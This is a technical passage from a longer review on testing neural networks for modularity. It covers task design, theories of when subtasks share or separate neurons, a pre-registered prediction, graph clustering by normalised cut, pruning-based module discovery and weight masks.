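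The properties can differ in difficulty even when they are equally frequent. A network can read the colour from a single pixel of the stroke, whereas "below 5" covers five digits with no obvious feature in common. The colour subtask may need so few weights that there is hardly a module to find. A single dissociation that harms only the digit subtask would then be especially weak evidence of a digit module. The position subtask in the what-and-where task has the same problem, since it needs no hidden neurons. Designers can make the subtasks closer in difficulty by choosing colours that are harder to tell apart, such as two similar shades of orange, or digits that are easier to tell apart, such as 0 and 1.

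Coloured digits also show that two subtasks can share all their inputs and still be easy to separate. A red digit appears in the image's red channel and a green digit in its green channel. Adding the channels gives the digit's shape whatever its colour, and subtracting one from the other gives the colour whatever the shape. Both calculations use the same pixels with different weights. Li and colleagues don't test whether trained networks keep such properties apart. Their theory assumes that the network has one subnetwork for each.

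### Same scene, different style

A designer can control the properties of photographs and paintings by making pairs, even though these images don't come with a list of shapes and positions. Saha and colleagues paired an image with two others, one showing the same scene in a different artistic style and one showing a different scene in the same style. They use "content" to mean what is in the scene and how it is laid out, and "style" to mean surface qualities such as texture and the range of colours.

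In Saha and colleagues' test set, every image has exactly 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. A complete grid of 100 scenes in 100 styles would fit this description. In such a grid, about 1% of the other images share a given image's content, and about 1% share its style. To score a part of the network's activity that should represent content, they take an image, find the 99 others with the most similar activity in that part, and count how many show the same scene. They also count how many share the image's style, which should be very few.

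This method works with existing networks trained on ordinary images, so it can test much larger and more realistic systems than tasks on a 5-by-5 grid can. But nobody trained those networks to report content and style, and there is no whole task that requires both. The properties are also very broad: content includes the identity, shape and layout of objects. A network with separate what and where modules would therefore have at least two modules for content, and a clean separation between content and style would not reveal them.

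## Deciding beforehand whether to expect a separate module

A failed search for modules is only informative if there was a good reason to expect them. Before training, the designer should work out what an efficient solution to the task would look like and whether anything in the training pushes a network towards it, since often nothing does.

### Same or different function, shared or separate inputs

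The table shows how an efficient network would handle two subtasks. "Efficient" here means that the network learns nothing twice and keeps unrelated computations from interfering with each other.

| | Separate inputs | Shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | Share, if the architecture allows it. Example: reading the left digit and reading the right digit | Share. Example: reading the left digit to compute d₁² and to compute d₁ × d₂ |
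| Different functions | Separate until the results have to meet. Example: reading a digit and counting the lines in the picture beside it | Share the early features. After that, it depends on the data and the training. Example: naming a shape and naming its position |

It is not obvious whether to expect one shared digit reader in the two-digit tasks. A single reader for both positions would be more efficient, but it would have to run twice. A fully connected network processes the whole image in one pass and uses each weight once, so a reader applied to the left digit can't also read the right one. Csordás and colleagues faced this limit when they tested whether such a network would reuse one adder for a + b and c + d, and they had to present the two pairs of numbers in separate passes, with the other pair's inputs set to zero.

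In halves-diff, a fully connected network receives both digits at once, so it has to learn to read digits twice. Finding that it did so is not evidence that it tends to specialise. This finding also doesn't show whether the two digit-reading computations use different neurons or are mixed in the same ones.

Csordás and colleagues chose tasks in which the layout of inputs and outputs worked against the efficient solution. Addition and multiplication used the same input and output units, which encourages sharing, so any separation would have to come from their different functions. The two additions used different units, which discourages sharing. The layout mattered more than what the network had to compute, so for an ordinary network the columns of the table are probably a better guide than the rows.

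### Sharing that the architecture imposes

A convolutional layer reuses its weights within a single pass because its filters slide over both digits. Removing a channel will therefore usually impair recognition of both digits, and a search for the weights each digit needs will find many of the same filters for both. Neither result is evidence about what training did, because the designer imposed the sharing by choosing a convolutional network.

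The activity can still be separate. Each channel's map holds responses to the left digit in its left half and responses to the right digit in its right half. An experimenter can check this by setting the left half of every map to zero, which should remove the information about the left digit and preserve the information about the right one, except perhaps near the border, where a filter covers parts of both.

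The reverse is true of the stack datasets, where the first layer has different weights for each digit but the responses to both fall on the same positions. Many convolutional networks also end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position in the map, so the two digits can again use different weights there. A prediction for a convolutional network should therefore specify the layer and whether it concerns weights or activity.

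### Reasons to expect separation

The oldest argument for expecting separate modules is that subtasks interfere with each other when one network learns them all. *One Network Fits All?* (Agarwala, Das and colleagues, 2021) traces this argument to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and co-workers, who warned that a single network trained on different subtasks at different times would learn slowly and generalise poorly. Caruana reported in 1997 that training on unrelated tasks together seemed to harm performance. Bullinaria's what-and-where results weaken the argument, because a better learning rule removed the benefit of splitting the network. The benefit returned when capacity was limited, so limited capacity is a more robust reason to expect separate modules.

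Separation also protects against noise. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, consider an output that should depend only on the input x₁. A network with separate parts computes f(x₁), while a mixed network may compute f(x₁) + g(x₂, x₃, x₄), where the contributions to g cancel to zero. The two networks give the same answers until noise disturbs the neurons. The cancellation then fails, and the irrelevant inputs affect the output. But most image networks are trained without such noise, so this robustness gives them no advantage during training.

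Another argument is that modules may help a network generalise. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) tested networks on inputs made of several CIFAR-10 photographs, each of which had to be classified. A modular network trained with the paper's own method generalised better than an undivided one. But on a simpler task of predicting sine waves, a modular network trained without that method did worse than the undivided network. Modules seem to help when they match the subtasks, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce that match.

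### Reasons to expect sharing

Training minimises the error in the answers, and separation usually doesn't reduce that error. Suppose two neurons carry the quantities *a* and *b*. We can replace them with neurons that carry (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, and the next layer can recover *a* by adding the two and dividing by √2. The answers and the sum of the squared weights stay the same, so weight decay, a common penalty on that sum, doesn't favour either version. Mixtures like this one far outnumber unmixed arrangements, so a network that starts from random weights is unlikely to reach an unmixed one by chance.

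Qian and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on a task that was easy to divide. The network received four independent numbers and had to compute a different function of each, with a separate output for each result. Training produced mixed connections with or without weight decay. The connections divided into four groups only when the researchers added noise that grew with a neuron's activity, or a penalty with a similar effect. Even with the penalty, the number of training examples needed for separation rose exponentially with the number of functions. This is strong evidence against expecting clean separation by default, even when the functions differ and the inputs are separate.

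Weight decay favours sharing when two subtasks can use the same feature. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* for neurons that use ReLU, the standard function that replaces negative totals with zero. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's output, so we can fix the length of every neuron's input weight vector at 1. The weight decay penalty for a neuron is then proportional to the length of its output weight vector.

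Suppose two neurons detect the same stroke. One sends it to the shape output with a weight of 3, and the other sends it to the position output with a weight of 4. Their combined penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. A single neuron that serves both outputs has a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. By the theorem, merging also lowers the penalty when the two lists of input weights are close enough but not identical. In a simulation with three outputs, Shenouda and colleagues started with 150 neurons. After training with weight decay, five were still active, with strong sharing between outputs, compared with 130 after training without it. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) also studied networks with one hidden layer and weight decay, and found that training on several tasks together can produce very different functions from training on each alone, even when the tasks aren't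 similar.

The merging theorem applies mainly to subtasks with shared inputs. A neuron that takes input only from the left half of an image shares no input pixels with one that takes input only from the right half, so their input weight vectors are √2 apart, which is not close. Weight decay therefore gives a reason to expect shape and position to share one set of stroke detectors, but no reason to expect two digits side by side to share one.

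Shared parts can also learn faster. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied a network with seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs, connected through a common middle layer. Each task sent one input group to one output group, with the same mapping every time. Every task used the middle weights, and these learned faster than the weights at either end, which only some tasks used. The network then handled combinations of input and output groups it had never trained on. But Saxe and colleagues chose the active paths by hand, and only one input group was active at a time, so the result doesn't transfer directly to two digits shown together.

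Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, found a related bias in ReLU networks without hand-set paths. Their networks received an object and one of three contexts, and had to list the object's properties, some of which applied only in one context. The networks behaved like four overlapping pathways, rather than having one part per context as an efficient designer might choose. Each of the context-specific pathways was active in two contexts and produced labels for all three, and other pathways removed the resulting errors. Adding contexts or hidden layers strengthened the tendency to reuse neurons. Removing one such pathway would harm performance in several contexts, even though the network is well organised.

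One undivided network can learn many unrelated tasks. Agarwala and colleagues proved this for wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in the standard way, where a code in the input specifies the task. If the codes are far enough apart, the network needs at most the total data for the separate tasks, times a factor that grows polynomially with the number of tasks. Some codes require much more data. If the network has to follow a decision tree of *h* yes-or-no questions, chosen from *d* features of the code, the data needed grows roughly as *d* to the power *h*. Agarwala and colleagues conclude that difficulty of learning can't by itself explain why brains have modules. But their networks do one task at a time. Most tasks with known subtasks require a network to do the subtasks simultaneously, and Agarwala and colleagues cite work in which simultaneous tasks interfere with each other.

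When a network has an ordinary loss and plenty of neurons, the sensible default is to expect subtasks to share part of the network. A designer who expects fully separate modules should be able to say what would cause them to form.

### When costly activity favours separate neurons

One such pressure is a cost on activity. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when it leads to separate neurons in a simple model. The model receives several sources, which are quantities that vary across the data, such as an object's height and its distance from the left edge. It has to encode them in neurons and then recover them perfectly:

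z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, z ≥ 0

Here *s* lists the sources, *z* lists the activities of the neurons, the *W*s are weights and the *b*s are constants. No activity may be negative, as with ReLU. Among all the solutions, the model selects the one that minimises

average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

which is the energy of the activity plus weight decay, with λ setting the balance between them. The representation is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

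Whether to expect a separate module depends on the constants. A source that can fall to −1 needs a constant of at least 1 to keep its neuron from going negative, and that constant uses energy on every example. A neuron that mixes two sources needs a constant large enough for their worst combination. If that combination never occurs, a smaller constant is enough.

Suppose two sources, s₁ and s₂, each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and all nine combinations are equally common. A modular solution uses the neurons s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. A mixed solution uses (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + *c* and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + *c*. Both solutions have the same total weight penalty, so only their activity matters in comparing them. If we remove the four corners, where both sources are at an extreme, five combinations remain and the largest sum falls from 2 to 1, so *c* can shrink from √2 to 1/√2.

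| Data | Energy of the modular solution | Energy of the mixed solution |
|---|---|---|
| All nine combinations | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Four corners removed | 2.80 | 1.80 |

The two sources are uncorrelated in both datasets, yet the cheaper solution changes.

For the general condition, subtract each source's average to get s̄, and choose its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best representation is modular if and only if, for every set of weights *w* that mixes the sources,

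(min w·s̄)² + Σ w_j w_k ⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ > Σ (w_j min s̄_j)²

The minimum is over the dataset, the middle sum runs over all ordered pairs of different sources, and the angle brackets mean an average. With w = (1, 1), the example gives 4 > 2 for the full grid. Without the corners, the left side is 1 and the condition fails. The value of λ makes no difference.

Stated geometrically, the condition is that the data must surround an ellipse whose shape depends on the minima and the correlations. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The full grid forms a square around it, but removing the grid's corners leaves a diamond that cuts through the circle.

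Separate neurons can be optimal even when two properties are strongly correlated. For example, suppose "red" and "below 5" agree in nine out of ten images of coloured digits, and each property is coded as −1 or 1. Separate neurons are still optimal because all four combinations occur. If one combination never occurs and the other three are equally common, neurons that mix the two properties are more efficient. To give separation a fair chance, a designer should therefore include every combination, especially those of extreme values.

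### What the theory assumes, and how far it holds

The model is linear, receives the sources directly rather than extracting them from an image, and recovers them perfectly. Because recovery must be perfect, even a very rare combination matters. Dorrell and colleagues relaxed this requirement by lowering the penalty for errors. On a dataset of four corners, one of which made up only 1% of the examples, the model then made mistakes on the rare corner and mixed the sources.

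The exact condition also applies only to sources that are single numbers. A digit is a category, not a quantity, so a network might represent it with ten on/off values instead of a single number. For sources with several dimensions, Dorrell and colleagues proved only that separation is optimal if the range of each source is independent of the other. Using all 100 digit pairs meets this requirement, but holding some back for a later test may not, and the theory then predicts neither separation nor mixing.

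The model perhaps differs most from ordinary practice in penalizing activity. Many networks use ReLU and weight decay, but relatively few penalize active neurons. The weight penalty can't replace the activity penalty, because in this model it is just as low for suitable mixtures, like the one in the example.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the predictions in nonlinear networks, including one trained on a what-and-where task. The input was a 9-by-9 grid divided into nine blocks, with one pixel on. A network with 25 hidden neurons had to report which block the pixel was in and its position within that block, each as a number from one to nine. With ReLU and penalties on weights and activity, the hidden neurons split into two groups, one for each property. Without these constraints, neurons responded to both properties. The split also appeared with letter-like shapes of five pixels and with separate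 output units for each answer.

They then changed which combinations occurred. Removing one corner combination left the split intact, as the linear condition would also predict for such a fine grid, but removing more of the corner produced mixed neurons. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or repeating them to create a correlation, disrupted the split less. The same pattern appeared in two nonlinear networks, one that reproduced three sources and one that reproduced rendered images. The image network, however, used a specialised method that restricts each neuron to a few fixed values. None of these feedforward tests used paired digits or an ordinary image classifier.

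Other evidence supports the role of non-negative activity. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) gives a similar two-neuron argument for why non-negative activity lines neurons up with the parts of a task. Saha and colleagues compared networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Individual neurons tended to specialise when activity couldn't be negative, but when it could, most neurons contributed similarly to both of the tasks being compared. Qian and colleagues' penalty also separated ReLU networks better than networks with tanh, a function that allows negative values and levels off at both ends. But networks with the sigmoid function also separated less than ReLU networks, even though sigmoid is never negative, so non-negative activity is not enough by itself.

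### How the starting weights can decide

Two networks with the same task, data and architecture can still end up organised differently. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, showed that the starting weights can determine whether a network becomes specialised. They use "specialised" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean that one neuron handles a feature alone while the others stay inactive. In an unspecialised network, several neurons redundantly handle the same feature.

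Their simplest case has two hidden neurons, one output and no nonlinearity. Each neuron has an imbalance, defined as its squared output weight minus the sum of its squared input weights, which stays constant throughout training. A neuron with a larger imbalance learns faster, at a rate proportional to √(4s² + λ²), where *s* is the strength of the relationship to be learned and λ here is the imbalance. With s = 1, a neuron with an imbalance of 3 learns about 1.8 times as fast as one with no imbalance. If the faster neuron finishes learning before the other has properly started, no error is left for the other to correct, and the network specialises.

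The same thing happened in nonlinear networks with two hidden neurons that learned to imitate a network with one. The strongest influence was how unequal the two output weights were at the start. Neurons became redundant when these weights started equal and specialised when they started very unequal, with both ReLU and sigmoidal activation functions. Earlier work had attributed the difference to the choice of activation function.

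The evidence from images is more limited. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct pictures of simple 3D scenes, changing only the scale of the starting weights. Networks that started with smaller weights in the early layers separated properties such as shape and colour better, with similar reconstruction error. They describe this result as preliminary.

Redundancy makes testing harder because removing one of two neurons that do the same work may have little effect. The initialisation scheme can also make a whole set of networks look more or less modular than the task would suggest. Repeating the training with new random weights from the same scheme doesn't solve this, so testers should state the scheme in their prediction and ideally try two.

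### A prediction to file before training

Suppose a tester shows networks two MNIST digits side by side, with all 100 pairs equally common. The networks have to name the left digit, the right digit and the last digit of their sum, so each reading has its own score. The tester trains ten copies of each network, all with ReLU, weight decay and the same initialisation scheme. In the fully connected networks, the tester searches for the hidden neurons that matter most for the left digit, up to a fixed number, and removes them. The tester sets the prediction's thresholds by judgement but must not change them afterwards. The prediction could read as follows:

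| Network and removal | Predicted result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected; remove the "left" neurons | The left digit suffers more, but accuracy on the right digit also falls by over 10 points in most copies | The inputs are separate, but nothing rewards clean separation |
| Fully connected, with a penalty on squared activity; remove the "left" neurons | The left digit falls below 30% and the right stays above 90% in at least eight copies | Activity is costly and non-negative, and every combination occurs |
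| Convolutional; remove whole channels from the first layer | Both digits suffer about equally | Both halves use the same filters |
| Convolutional; set the left half of every first-layer map to zero | The left digit falls to about 10% and the right stays above 90% | The responses lie in different places |

The tester also predicts the same results for the right digit, with left and right swapped. If the fully connected networks separate just as cleanly without the activity penalty, the prediction is wrong and something else must be causing the separation. If they don't separate even with the penalty, the theory that penalizing activity produces separate modules probably doesn't extend to this task, or the penalty was too weak. The tester should specify a range of penalties in advance to distinguish between these two explanations.

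## Grouping neurons by their connections

After training, the next step is to find parts of the network that might be modules. The least demanding way is to group neurons by the strength of their connections, which requires no images or list of subtasks. What the designer hopes to find therefore can't influence the groups. However, this method doesn't show what each group does.

### From a network to a graph

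Filan and colleagues turn a fully connected network into a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each neuron is a point, including the input pixels and the outputs. A line joins each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The graph does not include biases, the constants that neurons add to their totals.

In a convolutional network, each point in the graph is a channel in a hidden layer. The strength of a line between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the kernel connecting them. The graph leaves out the input channels and the fully connected layers at the end. Leaving out the input channels is a drawback for the stack datasets, because the weights applied to those channels are the only ones certain to differ between the two digits.

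### The normalised cut

To score a division into groups, take one group and add up the strengths of all the lines that leave it. Then divide by the group's volume, which is the total strength of the lines at each of its neurons, added over the neurons. The result is the share of the group's connection weight that leaves the group. The normalised cut, or n-cut, is the sum of these shares over all *k* groups:

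n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Dividing by the volume keeps the method from splitting off a single weakly connected neuron, because all of that neuron's connection weight would leave its group, giving it a share of 1, the worst possible.

Take a network with two pixels, two hidden neurons and these weights:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
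| Left pixel | 9 | 1 |
| Right pixel | 1 | 9 |

If the left pixel is grouped with A and the right pixel with B, each group has a volume of 20, and lines with a total strength of 2 leave it. The n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If the pixels form one group and the hidden neurons the other, every line runs between the groups and the n-cut is 2.

Filan and colleagues used 12 groups for their main results. With 12 groups, the worst possible score is 12, and a random division would score about 11 because a connection has roughly a one in twelve chance of ending in the group where it starts. Their fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

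### Finding the groups

These networks have more than 1,800 neurons, counting the pixels, so nobody can try every division. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Put the strengths of all the lines in a table *A*, and each neuron's total strength on the diagonal of a second table *D*. Subtract to get *L* = *D* − *A*.
2. Solve *Lu* = λ*Du*. Each solution *u* gives every neuron a number, and its λ is small if strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
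3. Keep the *k* solutions with the smallest λ. Every neuron now has *k* numbers, which serve as its coordinates.
4. Group neurons whose coordinates are close, using a standard method called k-means.

In the four-neuron example, the solution with the smallest λ gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The solution with the next smallest λ, 0.2, gives 1 to the left pixel and A, and −1 to the right pixel and B. K-means therefore puts each pair in its own group.

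### Why the weights need shuffling

Shuffling the weights within each layer keeps the mix of large and small weights but destroys their arrangement. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the arrangement must be responsible for the difference. Filan and colleagues call this comparison relative clusterability and the n-cut alone absolute clusterability.

There are six ways to arrange two 9s and two 1s in the table above. Two of them allow an n-cut of 0.2, and the other four allow 1.05 at best. A third of the possible shuffles therefore score as well as the example, so its clean division isn't evidence that it is unusually clusterable. Larger networks have far more possible arrangements, which makes a low score more informative. A network no more clusterable than its shuffles would have a lower n-cut than all 50 of them about once in 51 tries.

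A stricter control keeps the same connections between neurons and shuffles only the weights that remain after pruning (removing the smallest weights during training). Pruned networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST still scored lower than their shuffled copies, so the sizes of the remaining weights matter as well as their positions.

### Results on halves and stack

For the halves datasets, Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, then continued training while pruning 90% of the weights. For the stack datasets, they did the same with small convolutional networks. Each row of the table gives average scores for five pruned networks.

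| Task | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST halves-diff | 8.460 | 9.181 ± 0.033 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST halves-same | 8.923 | 9.036 ± 0.035 | 3 of 5 |
| Fashion halves-diff | 8.637 | 9.046 ± 0.028 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion halves-same | 8.447 | 8.800 ± 0.038 | 4 of 5 |
| MNIST stack-diff | 10.225 | 10.019 ± 0.039 | 0 of 5 |
| MNIST stack-same | 10.347 | 9.969 ± 0.040 | 0 of 5 |
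| Fashion stack-diff | 9.953 | 9.990 ± 0.044 | 0 of 5 |
| Fashion stack-same | 10.328 | 10.109 ± 0.039 | 0 of 5 |

On MNIST halves, having to read both digits made a clear difference. The gap between the network and its shuffles was 0.72, compared with 0.11 in the control. The second subtask had a much weaker effect with clothing, where the corresponding gaps were 0.41 and 0.35 and the control networks had the lower n-cut.

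The groups are also far from self-contained. On average, about 70% of a group's connection weight leaves it (8.460 divided by 12), compared with about 77% in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the clusterability study replaced, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

But 70% doesn't rule out a clean split between the digits, because the score for 12 groups depends on structure at a much finer scale than the designer's two subtasks. Suppose a network consisted of two unconnected halves, one for each digit, and we divided each half at random into six groups. Then five sixths of each group's weight, or 83%, would leave the group, though none would cross to the other half.

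The stack networks showed almost no relative clusterability. After pruning, the convolutional networks mostly scored worse than their shuffles. Before pruning, one of the five MNIST stack-diff networks and three of the five Fashion stack-diff networks beat every shuffle by small margins, and no control network did. The same architecture also showed no relative clusterability after pruning on ordinary single digits, so the weak results may be due to the network or the graph rather than the task.

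### Why two groups fail

The obvious remedy is to ask for two groups, which Filan and colleagues tried on ordinary MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, though not on halves. Most or all of the networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles when split into 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none of the 40 networks did when split into two. For two groups on MNIST, without dropout (a training method that switches off random neurons), the average n-cut was 0.333 for the networks and 0.330 for the shuffles.

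They conclude only that the number of groups mustn't be too small. A likely explanation is that the method puts the early layers in one group and the late layers in the other. If all the weights were the same size, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would score 0.337, very close to the observed value. Shuffling within a layer doesn't change the layer's total weight, so this cut scores exactly the same in every shuffled copy as in the trained network.

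A division into left and right would have to score below about 0.33 to beat the division by depth, which means less than about 17% of each side's weight could cross to the other side. That is a strict requirement for a network that must eventually combine the digits, so a search for two groups could miss two fairly distinct sets of neurons that each read one digit. Grouping the neurons one layer at a time would avoid this problem.

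### Clusters without subtasks

Even a large gap in n-cut between a network and its shuffles doesn't imply that the task has subtasks. Filan and colleagues trained networks to memorise 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, a task that can't be divided. After pruning, all ten networks trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, averaging 8.746 against the shuffles' 9.154. That gap, 0.41, is the same as for Fashion halves-diff. With 60,000 random images, too many to memorise, the gap disappeared. Clusters seem to develop whenever a network learns anything.

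Memorisation could explain some of the extra clustering on MNIST halves-diff. The pruned halves-diff networks got essentially all their training images right but 6% of the test images wrong, so they had probably memorised some of the training images. The halves-same networks got only 0.5% of the test images wrong. However, the halves-diff gap of 0.72 is larger than the gap from memorisation alone.

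Networks trained on the mixture of digits and lines had an n-cut of 7.955, between 7.361 for lines alone and 8.880 for digits alone. A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network, so this contradicts another prediction, that the mixture networks would be the most clusterable if different neurons handled digits and lines.

### What the groups respond to

To find out whether the groups on halves-diff are related to the two digits, researchers have to run the network on images. Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) did this for the first hidden layer in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, a version of the local-specialisation study under another title. They grouped neurons by weights or by how strongly their activities correlated, either across the whole network or layer by layer. For each neuron in a group, they mapped how its activity correlated with the brightness of each pixel.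 They then flipped the sign of the map for any neuron that responded in the opposite way to the others, and averaged the maps over the group.

Under all four ways of grouping, almost all the groups responded mainly to one half of the image. Random groups of the same size from the same layer were less one-sided. This is the most direct evidence that the groups follow the designer's division, but it covers only the first layer and compares pictures rather than scores. It is also less surprising for groups based on weights, because a first-layer neuron's activity depends directly on its weights from the pixels. Neurons grouped for their strong connections to the left half will therefore respond to the left half. The result is still informative because it shows that such neurons exist. If every neuron drew equally on both halves, no grouping could produce one-sided averages.

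Neurons that respond to the left half of an image don't necessarily identify the left digit. Removing a left-sided group and scoring each digit separately would help test whether they do, but Hod and colleagues ran their removal tests on networks trained on ordinary MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), where no such scores exist. In fully connected MNIST networks, removing a group based on the weights of the whole network caused a drop in accuracy roughly a quarter larger than removing random neurons did. Removing a group based on correlations across the whole network caused a drop roughly a fifth smaller than removing random neurons did. The damage was also more even across the ten digits than for random groups, so the groups didn't specialize in particular digits.

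*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also removes two groups at once, from different layers of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The paper infers that information flows between the groups if each matters when removed alone, but one no longer matters once the other is gone.

This inference would be wrong on halves-diff. Suppose an early group processes only the left digit and a later group processes only the right. Removing the early group reduces accuracy to about 10%, so also removing the later group barely lowers it further. Under the paper's rule, this would mean that information flows from the early group to the later one, even though the two are independent. A task that scores each digit separately would avoid this error.

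### Pruning until modules come apart

Patil and colleagues argue that ordinary training leaves too many connections for modules to be visible. They trained networks on a small logical task with four inputs and four outputs. Two of the outputs depended only on two of the inputs, and the other two outputs depended only on the remaining inputs. To measure how strongly an input was connected to an output, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along each path between them and added up the products. With one hidden layer, unrelated inputs and outputs had clearly weaker connections than related ones. With two or three hidden layers, none of the six networks tested showed a clear difference. These networks still gave the right answers, so the signals from irrelevant inputs must have cancelled out or passed through inactive neurons.

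Neural Sculpting removes the neurons and connections that a network doesn't need to maintain its accuracy. It first removes the neurons with the lowest value of |∂ℒ/∂a × a|, where *a* is the neuron's activity and ℒ is the error. This value estimates how much the error would change if the activity became zero. The network then trains again. If it can't regain its original accuracy, the procedure goes back one step and removes fewer neurons. When no more neurons can be removed, it does the same with individual connections, starting with the smallest. Removing neurons first matters because removing connections alone separated unrelated inputs but often failed to reveal a densely connected part that several outputs used.

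The method lists the later neurons that each neuron can reach through the remaining connections, then groups neurons in the same layer that have similar lists. For the digit tasks, it joins two groups in adjacent layers if at least 60% of the connections leaving the earlier group go to the later one, and at least 60% of those entering the later group come from the earlier one.

When the task was to name two digits, 33 of 36 trials produced two completely separate modules. The trials covered three widths, three depths and four random starts, so the result doesn't depend on one architecture. But the procedure looks for the sparsest network that still works, so the result shows that separate modules are sufficient for the task and that pruning can find them, not that an ordinary network contains them.

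The layered task, in which three logical outputs combine the two digits, is a harder test. The method usually found the three output modules, but it found the two input modules only in deeper networks. Even there, it tended to group the middle layers into a single module. Patil and colleagues suspect that the networks weren't deep enough. In a purely logical task with five levels, networks with too few layers also merged the later steps.

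In the logical tasks, many trials counted as unsuccessful had recovered a different arrangement that computed the same function with a few more connections, in some cases two, four or six.

### Grouping by responses or by effects

Neurons can belong together because they respond to the same things or because they affect the same things. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these upstream and downstream similarity. The two can disagree completely, as in these examples:

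| Pair of neurons | Similar responses? | Similar effects? |
|---|---|---|
| One holds the value of the left digit, the other that of the right, and both feed a single output that gives the sum | No | Yes |
| Both detect the same stroke, but one feeds the shape outputs and the other the position outputs | Yes | No |

Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 fully connected networks on MNIST and grouped the neurons of each hidden layer using four measures, each with and without a correction for neurons with unusually large values. The two upstream measures were how two neurons' activities varied together across images and how sensitive both were to the same pixels. The two downstream measures were how both neurons changed the outputs and how the effect of one on the error depended on the other. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groups, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream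 groups had little in common with the downstream ones, and training made them only slightly more similar.

MNIST has no known subtasks, and Lange and colleagues say that the two kinds of grouping might agree better on a more structured task. Naming two digits is probably such a task, because the neurons that respond to the left image should also be the ones that affect the left outputs. Neural Sculpting uses a downstream criterion, grouping neurons by what they can reach. This choice makes no difference when the task is naming two digits, but it would on halves-diff, where both digits affect all ten outputs. A downstream method could then put the neurons that read the two digits in one group, even if each digit had its own neurons. A designer who predicts a separate module for reading each digit should therefore group neurons by their responses, while one who predicts separate modules for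 shape and position should also look at the neurons' effects.

Dropout raised Lange and colleagues' modularity score more than any other method they tried, although they had also expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The neurons had become near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy can replace a neuron that is switched off. Dropout also made the weights of Filan and colleagues' networks more modular, lowering the n-cut after pruning from 8.880 to 8.350 on single digits. A group of copies scores well with either method but may not perform a real subtask. Hod and colleagues doubt that copies explain all of their results, because networks trained without dropout or weight decay often had more distinctive groups.

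### What connections can prove

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change the n-cut without changing the network's outputs. Suppose the weights connecting a neuron to its own group total 10, all on its inputs, and its output weights to other groups also total 10, so half of its weight leaves the group. Tripling its input weights and bias and dividing its output weights by three changes these totals to 30 and 3.3, so only a tenth leaves. Filan and colleagues rescaled neurons to a standard size when training networks to be clusterable, but measured ordinary networks without rescaling them.

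The weights also don't show how much signal each connection carries. The corners of MNIST images are always black, so the weights from those pixels never affect an answer, however large they are. In an unpruned network, these weights still count towards the n-cut.

Missing connections are much better evidence. If no path leads from the left image to an output, that output can't depend on the left digit, and no experiment is needed to confirm it. The separate modules that Patil and colleagues found meet this standard, but networks pruned by 90% generally don't. With 256 neurons per layer, each neuron keeps about 26 connections to the next layer on average, which gives it more paths to the layer after that than there are neurons in it. Almost every pixel can therefore still reach almost every output, and only tests on the running network can show which paths matter.

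## Finding the weights that each subtask uses

Csordás and colleagues developed a test for modules that starts from a subtask and searches the trained network for a small set of weights that can do it with every other weight switched off. Grouping neurons by their connections, by contrast, considers the subtasks only afterwards. Csordás and colleagues search for weights rather than neurons because two subtasks can use the same neuron but different weights. They also think the weights do the computing, while neurons do little more than connect them.

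### Training a mask

A weight mask is a list of on/off switches, one per weight. A network with a million weights has 2 to the power of a million possible masks, so nobody can try them all. Instead, the experimenter trains the mask in much the same way as a network:

1. Train the network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a number *l*, which sets the probability that the weight is on: σ(*l*) = 1/(1 + e^−*l*). Csordás and colleagues start every weight at 0.9, or *l* ≈ 2.2.
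3. Draw an on or off setting for every weight from these probabilities, and run the network on examples of one subtask.
4. Adjust the *l*s to reduce the error on the subtask plus a penalty, α times the sum of the *l*s, which pushes every weight towards off.
5. After many thousands of repetitions, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.
6. Run the kept weights alone on both subtasks. Then invert the mask, so that only the other weights are on, and score both subtasks again.

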